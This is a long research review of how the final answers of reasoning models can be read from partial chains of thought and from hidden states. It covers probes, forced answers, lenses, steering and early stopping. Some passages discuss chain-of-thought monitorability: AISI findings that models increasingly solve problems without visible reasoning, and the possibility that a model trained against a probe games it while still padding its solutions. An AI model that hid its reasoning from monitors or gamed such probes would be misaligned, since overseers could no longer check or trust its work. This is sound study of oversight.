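Today's reasoning models write much longer chains, and their text may go on weighing options after the forced answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning:

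- a forced answer
- a probe that combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far
- a monitor, in this case the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sees only the question, the options and the text so far

The experiments used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that require several steps of reasoning.

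On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rate at which the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning and the rates for the other two.

| Model | Questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
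|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model could already give its answer but the text doesn't reveal it. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was performative on the easier questions but almost never on the harder ones. GPT-OSS fits this pattern less well, since its figures for the hard questions are still about half those for the easy ones.

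Part of the gap probably comes from the monitor's instructions, which were to answer "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option, and to prefer caution to an early guess. The other two methods always pick a letter, so they are sometimes right by chance while the monitor is still answering "N/A". The measure also compares rates of change, so it would not detect a constant lead.

The probe predicted the model's answer with 88% accuracy on MMLU-Redux, averaged over positions in the text, compared with 32% for an ordinary linear probe. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28%, which is about chance. They take this as evidence that the probe reads the answer from the hidden states rather than computing it. The control doesn't establish this, because random labels could not teach any probe to answer new questions, however much it could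 compute. The forced answers are more helpful here because they need no training and gave a similar contrast between the two sets of questions.

Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, even though the probe could still find the final answer. The researchers suggest that a model cut off partway through its reasoning may build a plausible answer from whatever it is working on. A drop in forced-answer accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost its answer.

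Performance can also dip because easier problems drop out of the sample. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem, but not what its answer would be. The sample shrank from 1,500 chains after four tokens to 566 after 512, because the chains for easier problems had already ended. The probes did worse on the remaining chains, but their performance was fairly steady when David looked at easy and hard problems separately. Forced answers plotted by token count would be affected in the same way, so accuracy could fall along the curve even if no individual answer got worse.

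### The sentence that settles the answer

Scalena and colleagues looked in each chain of thought for the commitment boundary, the sentence that raises the model's confidence the most. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), ZebraLogic logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond.

Across 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b's solutions to MATH-500, the rise in confidence at the boundary was a median of 4.6 times the second-largest rise. Confidence was mostly close to either its level without reasoning or its final level. So in most chains, a single sentence took the model from having no clear answer to having its final one.

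The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. This seems to disagree with Boppana and colleagues, who found that difficulty made a large difference. The choice of problems may explain the discrepancy. Scalena and colleagues dropped problems that the model could already answer without reasoning, which removed the easy recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text. Dropping these problems also makes the average boundary later than it would be for all problems, because the model could answer them at step zero.

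Another filter removed chains in which two different answers began with the same token, because confidence is measured only on the first token. It removed about 9% of chains overall but 51 of Gemma's 90 chains on AIME 2025, so Gemma's boundary on that task comes from only 39 chains.

Before the boundary, the models sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence and later abandoned it. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to MATH-500, chains with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains without them. When the model solved the same problem several times, it tended to make the same guesses, and the median overlap between the sets of guesses from two chains was 0.71. The guesses therefore seem to depend on the problem and are unlikely to be noise from the forced-answer prompt.

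### Whether the later text does anything

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this on gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 by changing some of the numbers in the text by up to five and forcing the model to answer again.

| Numbers changed | Answers that survived damage before the boundary | Answers that survived damage after it |
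|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Damage before the boundary did much more harm, but in that condition the researchers also deleted everything after the boundary, where the model might have repeated the correct result. When they damaged text after the boundary, they kept the whole chain, including the undamaged reasoning that had led to the answer. Keeping the later text in the first condition would probably have saved some of the answers and narrowed the gap.

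The right-hand column also shows that damaging half of the numbers in the later text changed 28% of answers, so this text evidently still affects the model's answers. The result doesn't show whether the undamaged text was doing anything useful.

Checking is the most obvious use of reasoning written after the correct answer becomes readable. Suppose a model works out Carmen's total as 30 + 40 = 70 and then adds the numbers again. The forced answer is 70 both before and after the check, so the check appears to have done nothing. But if the model had written 5 × 8 = 45 and got 75, the same check might have caught the mistake. The model can't predict which of its checks will be unnecessary.

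The definitions make this harder to see. In one of Parekh and Goyal's examples, a model first answers 1,200 and then corrects this to 200. The correction counts as useful because it comes at the commitment point, the first step at which the model's forced answer is correct. If the model had got 200 straight away and then checked it, the check would count as performative. Whether a check counts as useful therefore depends on whether it finds an error.

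Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which stopping when the probe was confident would have returned the wrong answer. They asked DeepSeek-R1 what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe reached about 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, late in the reasoning, the text covered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe changed to the correct answer.

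The wording of a step is a poor guide to whether the answer is still open. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. When Boppana and colleagues compared whole chains, they found that backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations were less than half as frequent in chains where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest). But these moments did not reliably come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction. Their frequency gives some indication of how uncertain the model was on a question, but doesn't show which sentence resolved the uncertainty.

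Lanham and colleagues also tested a step's influence more directly by replacing one sentence with a mistaken version, letting the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning, and checking the final answer. The area above the curve was larger than for truncation in all eight tasks. On ARC Easy it was 0.07 compared with 0.02, and on AQuA it was 0.52 compared with 0.44. Some answers that stayed the same when the text was removed therefore changed when it contained an error. When an answer didn't change, the model may have ignored the mistaken sentence, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Only a correction would show that the later steps were useful, so a researcher would have to read the new reasoning to tell which had happened.

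### Stopping early to save tokens

A stopping rule can be worthwhile even if it occasionally stops the model before it would have corrected a wrong answer. Forcing an answer after every sentence would take too much compute in normal use, so both groups trained probes to detect when the model could stop.

Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached a set confidence level, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens.

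Scalena and colleagues' probe classified each sentence as containing no guess, a temporary guess or the final guess. On MATH-500, the median saving was 35% for gpt-oss-20b, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma. Gemma's larger saving came with more errors, because the probe never detected the boundary in 25% of its chains and stopped too soon in 16%.

The researchers also measured how stopping early affected gpt-oss-20b's accuracy. When they stopped at the first sentence that the probe labelled as final, the model kept 89% of its accuracy on MATH-500 and used 39% fewer tokens. When they waited for five such sentences in a row, it kept 98% and used 26% fewer tokens. The same probe did poorly on logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and token use fell by only 6%. These figures come from the filtered problems, on which reasoning had made a difference. Easy questions that need no reasoning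 would allow larger savings.

### Training models to stop sooner

Parekh and Goyal train models not to write the extra text. They start from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model writes eight solutions to each problem and training makes the correct ones more likely. They use forced answers on a copy of the model that does not receive this training to find which steps come after the commitment point, then train a probe to recognise such steps from the copy's hidden states. During reinforcement learning, the probe scores every new solution, and a correct solution gets no reward if its score is too high.

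The table compares this method with the same training without the filter. "Flagged" means that the probe classified the text as performative.

| Task | Flagged, ordinary training | Flagged, filtered training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
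| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal summarise the reduction in flagged solutions as 11–100%. The 100% comes from GSM8K, where flagged solutions fell from three out of 500 to none. On MMLU-Redux they fell by 50%, from eight to four. The drop on ToolUse is within the margin of error. The only large effect is on LiveCodeBench, where flagged solutions fell from 35 out of 131 to 10.

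Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell by four problems in that test, a difference too small to mean much. Parekh and Goyal's headline figure for this task is a rise from 30% to 37%, but this compares each model's best result from any point in training, and each condition had only one training run.

The probe that produced these figures also controlled the rewards, so a model might have learned to score well on the probe while still padding its solutions. Two checks make this less likely. In the first, a separate language model without access to the probe's scores judged 49% of LiveCodeBench solutions to be free of padding after ordinary training and 73% after filtered training. In the second, the researchers labelled new solutions using fresh forced answers, and the original probe still separated the two kinds perfectly.

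The probe did not always flag shorter solutions less often. A model trained with a length penalty wrote the shortest LiveCodeBench solutions, but the probe flagged 37.4% of them, more than after ordinary training. On MMLU-Redux, the filter made solutions 5% longer but halved the number flagged.

Parekh and Goyal also found that LiveCodeBench solutions in the top third of probe scores were correct about 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the bottom third. They interpret this as a "confidence ritual", in which the model keeps writing because it already has the solution. Some of the difference follows from their definition, because the probe was trained on labels that count chains without a commitment point as having no performative steps.

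### Eleven languages

A forced answer can be right because the text before the cut already states it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these cases from those in which the answer had not yet appeared. They gave reasoning models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and made the models reason in the language of the question. For each language, they used 250 school problems from a translated part of GSM8K and competition problems from AIME.

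The researchers cut each chain at regular intervals and recorded two things. One was accuracy *a*(*r*) when the model kept a share *r* of its reasoning. The other was *g*(*r*), the share of correct forced answers for which the right number was already in the text. They combined the two into a latent reasoning score:

$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,(1 - g(r))\,dr$$

The score is high if the model is often right before it has written the answer down. If half of the model's forced answers at some cut are right, and the text already contains the answer in a fifth of those cases, that cut contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The table also gives the average of *a*(*r*) over the whole chain.

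| Model and language | School problems: average accuracy | School problems: LRS | AIME: average accuracy | AIME: LRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B, English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Nemotron-32B, English | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

R1-Qwen-32B could often give the answer to a school problem before the answer appeared in its written reasoning, and it could do this more often in English and German than in Swahili. It rarely could on the competition problems in any language. The scores there are low partly because the model's accuracy was low, and a problem it can't solve doesn't count as solved early.

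Nemotron shows why the second measurement is necessary. Its average accuracy on English school problems was higher than R1-Qwen's, but this doesn't necessarily mean it was better at working silently. It usually wrote the right answer within about the first fifth of its reasoning and then went on reflecting, so most of its early successes could have come from copying that answer.

Liu and colleagues then used the logit lens to record the rank of the right answer's first token at each layer. Within each model, the plots of rank against layer had similar shapes in every language, including those with low accuracy. The hidden states for languages such as German and Chinese were also closer to those for English than Telugu's were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use a shared process centred on English.

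The lens results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Qwen models split numbers into digits, and, as with Huginn, any digit may rise in rank once the model is about to print a number. That alone could make the curves similar across languages.

### Answers without any reasoning

The other possible source of a correct forced answer is the question itself, which stays in the input at every cut. Experiments on written reasoning therefore need to test the model at step zero, before it has written any reasoning, just as experiments on latent steps do. In Liu and colleagues' study, R1-Qwen-32B solved about 20% of the school problems at step zero in several languages, including English, French and Chinese. Boppana and colleagues' probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer better than chance while the model was still reading the question.

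Some of these immediate answers may come from memory, since the school problems are public. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing one number in each problem that a model had solved at step zero. R1-Qwen-32B still gave the old answer to 32% of the edited English problems without reasoning. It did so for 20% with reasoning, partly because about one edit in ten left the right answer unchanged. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the model solved 81% without reasoning, so it had not simply memorised the wording.

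Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute their answers, but they counted how often the models gave the old answer to an edited problem, not how often the models found the new one. The other 68% of answers could include many wrong guesses.

The reading at step zero is becoming more important because newer models can do more without visible reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and tracks their monitorability, meaning how easily monitors can catch them doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

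One of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts ordinary text more accurately. Some architecture changes also help. OpenAI calls the ability to reason without written steps an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*,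 draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped model can run many more layers before it writes its first token, which would give it more computation for solving a problem at step zero.

A stronger model can answer more problems at step zero, before any written reasoning. If a study drops those problems, as Scalena and colleagues do, the stronger model is left with fewer and harder ones. Its commitment boundaries may then come later than a weaker model's, even though it needs written reasoning less often. If a study keeps those problems, many of its chains will appear performative from the first sentence.

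A step-zero reading also gives the model less computation than a later cut does, because the layers run at every token before the cut. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, but Brauer and colleagues later found large gains from similar filler in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. For models like these, a rise between step zero and step five could come from the extra tokens rather than the content of the five sentences. Replacing the sentences with filler of the same length would show how much of the rise depends on their content.

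## Whether a readable answer is settled and used

Forced answers and probes can recover some answers before a model has written any reasoning, but two studies seem to disagree about how often. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) predicted final answers from hidden states before the reasoning began. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that precise answers became readable only a step or two before the reasoning ended.

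### Early answers on some tasks, late answers on others

Cox and colleagues gave five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions that had only two possible answers, "yes" and "no". Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the colon. They averaged the states from questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and did the same for "no". The probe is the difference between the two averages:

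$$w = \mu_{\mathrm{yes}} - \mu_{\mathrm{no}}$$

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and *w*. The table gives the ROC-AUC (AUC for short) averaged over the five models, and random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | What the model judges | AUC | Change in accuracy from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Whether a sentence mixes historical periods | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
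| Social Chemistry | Whether an action is acceptable | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sports Understanding | Whether a statement about sport is plausible | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical Deduction | Whether a statement fits clues about the order of objects | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The probe's AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but never for Logical Deduction, where it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Cox and colleagues think the models work out the Logical Deduction answers during the written reasoning. The other results fit this explanation only loosely. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions as on Logical Deduction, even though the probe did well on the sports questions. Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning on Logical Deduction than any other model did, 24 points, but it also had the highest AUC on that task.

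An answer that a probe can predict almost perfectly can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with "...", no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models usually didn't need the reasoning to answer. But when given reasoning that contained a mistake, the models often followed it, changing between 52% and 78% of their answers on Anachronisms, depending on the model.

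Xu and colleagues used a trained readout called Tele-Lens:

$$\mathrm{lens}_T(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W B\,\mathrm{GeLU}(A h))$$

The matrix *A* compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and *B* expands the result to the original length. Training adjusts *A* and *B* but does not change the unembedding *W*. Xu and colleagues trained Tele-Lens to predict final answers on 12 tasks that shared 20 possible answer tokens, mostly option letters. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same tasks.

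The Tele-Lens paper's clearest example of a late answer is Parity, which asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The smaller model counts through the sequence in writing. After the fourth-, third- and second-to-last digits, Tele-Lens gave the right answer a probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, Tele-Lens's accuracy instead jumped near the start of the reasoning.

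Parity is an extreme case because an unfinished count reveals so little about the answer. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the counted digit occurs 18 times in a sequence of 41. If it is equally likely to appear at any position, the parity after 40 digits matches the final parity only 56% of the time. A late reading shows that the model didn't skip ahead on this task, but in most tasks the earlier steps reveal more about the answer.

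The two studies also trained their probes to predict different things. Cox and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and task, and used the meaning of the answer as the label even though the models answered with letters. When they applied the unembedding to their probe directions, some of the top words were general concepts such as "impossible". A state can represent that something is impossible before the model has linked this to option A or B. Tele-Lens usually had to predict the letter itself, from a larger set of answers shared across tasks.

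Allowing for these differences, the results mostly agree. Answers become readable early when a model can judge the question without written steps, and late on tasks such as Parity, where Xu and colleagues' models scored close to chance when they answered immediately.

Cox and colleagues call the early signal a "pre-committed answer", but Xu and colleagues consider it a vague impression, because on almost all tasks Tele-Lens was less accurate at the start than the model was when answering without reasoning. This is weak evidence for their view, since a direct answer uses all the model's layers while Tele-Lens has only two small matrices. For some questions, the early signal was reliable enough to justify skipping the reasoning. When Xu and colleagues did so whenever Tele-Lens was confident within the first five tokens, Qwen3-32B answered 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions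 directly, but none of the Parity questions. Accuracy over all the tasks fell by 0.03 points.

### The answer at the question mark

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) looked for early answers without training a probe. They asked Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands, and told it to reason in steps. At the question mark, before the model had written "Australia", the Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 and the logit lens from layer 27.

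They then tested the model on 400 questions of four types and kept the 258 it answered correctly. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer, for any token before the reasoning. For comparison, they applied the same rule to a plausible wrong answer.

| Type of question | Correct answers | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Wrong answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
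| Combining two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps in a row | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The ordering puzzles come from the same collection as Cox and colleagues' Logical Deduction questions, so two quite different readouts did worst on the same kind of problem.

A lens has about a thousand chances to rank the answer first on a question with 30 tokens. The results for wrong answers show that having that many chances doesn't by itself produce many successes. Wrong answers are a less complete check for questions with several steps, because some of those ask for a truth value, and a lens biased towards "True" would do well on them if most of the right answers were "True".

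Zahedi and colleagues didn't change any hidden states in this experiment, so they don't claim that the model used the early answer. The model might have written its reasoning to fit "Canberra", or it might have derived the capital again from "Australia".

### Probes that read the next candidate

Suppose a model solving Carmen's problem has written "so the total is" and is about to write "70". Its hidden state has to contain the information that will produce that number, so a probe for the final answer would succeed here because the answer is the next word. Likewise, if the model is comparing several candidates, its hidden state just before it names one must contain information about that candidate, even when the model is about to reject it.

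*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tests for this by training the same kind of probe on two targets at the same position. One target is the candidate that the model will mention next, and the other is its final answer. The probe gives candidate *k* the score

$$s_k = (Ux)^{\top}(V a_k)$$

where *x* is the hidden state, *a*ₖ is a vector for the candidate, and the trained matrices *U* and *V* reduce each of them to four numbers.

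The main test used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles with no surface cues to the right candidate. The researchers took runs that ended correctly and applied the probes just before the model first named a wrong candidate, if it hadn't yet named the right one. They also ran a test on logical deduction puzzles, but there the model had too rarely left the right candidate unnamed by that point, so some of those readings came after it had named the right candidate.

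| Model and task | Next candidate | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 | 0.211 | 0.166 | 0.173 |

Chance accuracy is higher for the next candidate than for the final answer because the next candidate is never the right one, which leaves one fewer to choose from. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, accuracy was 0.73 above chance for the next candidate and 0.04 above chance for the final answer, which is within the range that chance could produce. The difference was 0.70 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.74).

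The final answer did become readable just before the model wrote it. In the conclusion, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.18 at sixteen tokens before the answer to 0.39 at four tokens before and 0.86 at one token before, then fell to 0.39 two tokens after it. Some of the late jumps that Xu and colleagues found could therefore occur because the model was about to write the answer. On Parity, a model finishes counting shortly before it writes the answer, so a jump there could come either from working out the answer or from being about to write it.

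A weak probe could also produce a low score for the final answer. To check, the researchers added the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state and retrained the probe. Accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B was 0.975 with the full vector, 0.317 with a tenth of it and 0.249 with a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 with nothing added. The probe could evidently detect a faint signal of this kind, but the model might represent its answer along some other direction.

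The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with its thinking mode on and the researchers used a more powerful type of probe, which combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far. They tested one probe for the final answer and another for the next letter in the text, wherever those letters differed. At layer 22, the final-answer probe beat a rule of always giving the most common letter by 0.63, and the next-letter probe beat it by 0.23.

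The probe predicted the model's own choice, not the correct answer. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the right one 12% of the time. It also beat the simple rule by 0.40 before the text mentioned any letter. But the final answer is an easier target than the next letter for a probe that combines many positions, because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next letter keeps changing. The size of the gap between the two targets therefore doesn't measure how much information the states hold about each.

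The two settings differ in model, task, probe and choice of positions. To find out which of these differences mattered, the researchers tested two models on both tasks with the same method. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next candidate failed to learn. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 improved on their training data, and the researchers stopped before calculating any accuracies. Qwen3-8B's probes also failed a training check. The information may still have been present, since a simpler probe had found the next candidate 97% of the time in Qwen3.5-4B on the same puzzles, although with thinking mode off.

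In the comparison, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU, by 0.36 at layer 19. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they changed a rule after an early check failed. If it holds, the choice of model can't fully explain the difference, since the same model gave opposite results in the two settings.

### Changing the hidden state

To find out whether a model uses a readable answer, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see what happens to the answer. Cox and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe direction to the hidden state at every token after the prompt:

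$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha w$$

They started with questions the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the opposite answer. As a baseline, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*.

Steering along the probe direction changed more answers than steering along random directions for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. As random steering grew stronger, it tended to change about half of the answers, which is what we would expect if the model were guessing between "yes" and "no". Strong steering also produced more outputs without a recognisable answer, so the researchers ended most of their tests early.

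The steering continued while the model was writing its answer, so it could have made "yes" a more likely word at the last moment without changing any earlier belief. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the two effects would require stopping the steering before the answer phrase.

Cox and colleagues also have evidence that steering affected the reasoning. In one case, the model justified its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. They argue that inventing a suitable premise requires working reasoning, so the model hadn't simply broken down. But when another language model classified 200 of the steered outputs, it labelled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Only 47 were classified as having false premises and a valid conclusion, as in the Messi example. Another 40 were classified as having true premises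 and an invalid conclusion, and the other five as sound. Much of the reasoning was therefore incoherent, and some of the changed answers may come from general damage to the model.

Steering along the probe direction had almost no effect on the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, the only model in the study that its developers had trained to reason at length. This was true even on Anachronisms, where the probe predicted the model's answer with an AUC above 0.9.

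The DecisionDepth study also tried steering but discarded the result. It first tested the method at the point where the model writes its answer, where steering should be most likely to work. Steering changed none of 400 answers there, so a failure elsewhere would have been uninformative.

They then replaced whole hidden states. At layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, they copied the state from just before the model named one candidate to the position just before it named another. The model then named the copied candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the copied state came from a random position. The replacement hardly affected the final answer, which changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the researchers changed nothing. The experiment was exploratory, and the researchers hadn't decided beforehand how small an effect would count as no effect.

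Zahedi and colleagues compared two positions where the same word was readable. They gave Gemma-3-4B the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". With the Jacobian lens, they could read "Texas" at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last token from layer 23. They then used Jacobian lens directions to replace "Texas" with "California" in a hidden state. Across 40 pairs of American cities, swapping states this way at the city token produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, compared with at most 8% at the last token.

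They conclude that the model works out the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token. The evidence at the city token is strong, because the swap there made the model give the new answer they had predicted. The conclusion about the last token depends on a failed edit, which may have failed because of the method rather than because the model doesn't use that copy. On the Dallas question, the swap at the last token did change the output, but to "California" rather than to a capital. And when Zahedi and colleagues used the same method to exchange words in antonym questions, it almost never worked, even though copying the whole hidden state worked 80% of the time.

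### Readable information with little influence

Information can be readable at every layer of a network while the model depends on it in only a few. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found an example in Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model trained on text and images. They gave it navigation problems, which ask whether a described route ends where it began, and true-or-false logic expressions. A probe on the full hidden state identified the type of problem, not its answer, with 100% accuracy at every layer. The type is easy to recognise because the two kinds of problem use such different words.

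Zhang and colleagues then removed one direction *v* from the hidden states:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h^{\top}v)\,v$$

The direction is the difference between the model's average text and image embeddings. Removing it at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on the logic expressions by 5.6 points. Removing it at layer 6 or 7 lowered navigation accuracy by about 21 points, while removing it at any one of layers 0 to 4 lowered it by no more than 6. In a separate run, removing it at layer 20 had no clear effect. The probe scored perfectly at all 32 layers, so its score did not show where removing the direction would affect accuracy.

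The model solved 42% of the navigation problems before the intervention and 14% afterwards. Guessing yes or no should give about 50%, so many of its responses may have been neither "yes" nor "no", and the drop may not be purely a loss of spatial reasoning.

A probe on the hidden states of Emu3, another model in the study, could tell whether a route ended ahead of or behind its starting point with 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common label. Emu3 itself answered only 12–18% of the navigation problems correctly. Its hidden states contained useful information about the route that the model didn't turn into right answers.

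*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* looks for a similar separation across written steps. In this study, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) introduced a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the margin *M* by which the right answer's score exceeded its strongest competitor's. The influence of the step is the percentage of the margin that was lost:

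$$I = 100 \times \frac{M_{\mathrm{intact}} - M_{\mathrm{damaged}}}{|M_{\mathrm{intact}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the influence is −50, which means the damaged reasoning made the right answer more likely.

Ye and colleagues report that influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the reasoning and then fades, while the model keeps tracking the task internally. But they tested three models on three tasks, and only three of the nine peaks fall within that range. On PrOntoQA, influence peaked at the last step for two of the models.

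The fading could occur even if the model uses late steps, because a later mistake leaves more sound steps before it. The researchers delete every step after the mistake, so a mistake in step two of an eight-step solution leaves one sound step, while a mistake in step eight leaves seven, which may be enough for the right answer. Ye and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest replacing a step without deleting the rest. Scalena and colleagues kept the later text when they damaged numbers after the commitment boundary, and some answers still changed.

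The evidence that information stays readable is indirect. Ye and colleagues mainly compared the pattern of hidden states in intact and damaged runs, rather than decoding an answer, and in most cases found no significant change after the peak. They also trained probes. In their most striking result, a probe recovered the depth of nested brackets from Gemma-2-9B with 82% accuracy while the model solved none of the bracket problems. But the written steps state the depth, as in "stack depth is 2", so a probe at the end of a step may only be reading a number in the text. The depth also doesn't determine which kind of bracket to close next.

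Their PrOntoQA results make a better comparison. Probes predicted whether the conclusion was true with about 92% accuracy in all three models, though this figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the more common answer occurred. The influence of the written steps averaged 84 in DeepSeek-Coder, 21 in Llama and −52 in Gemma. The models differed greatly in how much they depended on the written reasoning, even though this information was equally readable in all three.

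### When an intervention misleads

A model can keep two copies of an answer and need only one. Removing either copy alone would then leave the output unchanged, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Liang and Pan's small CODI models came close to this, since any one of the first four latent steps usually gave the answer position enough information to produce the answer.

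*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel case in mice. While a mouse prepares a movement, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered with help from the other. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Only the second experiment showed that the two sides were backing each other up.

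When a researcher removes an attention head, later parts of the language model also sometimes make up for some of the loss. The measured effect is then smaller than the head's normal contribution, by an amount that depends on the input.

Interventions can exaggerate a part's role too. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches, which stop singing properly as soon as experimenters silence a certain brain region but recover after losing it permanently. Suddenly silencing the region had disturbed other regions that could function without it. Zeroing a hidden state could have a similar effect because it gives later layers an abnormal input.

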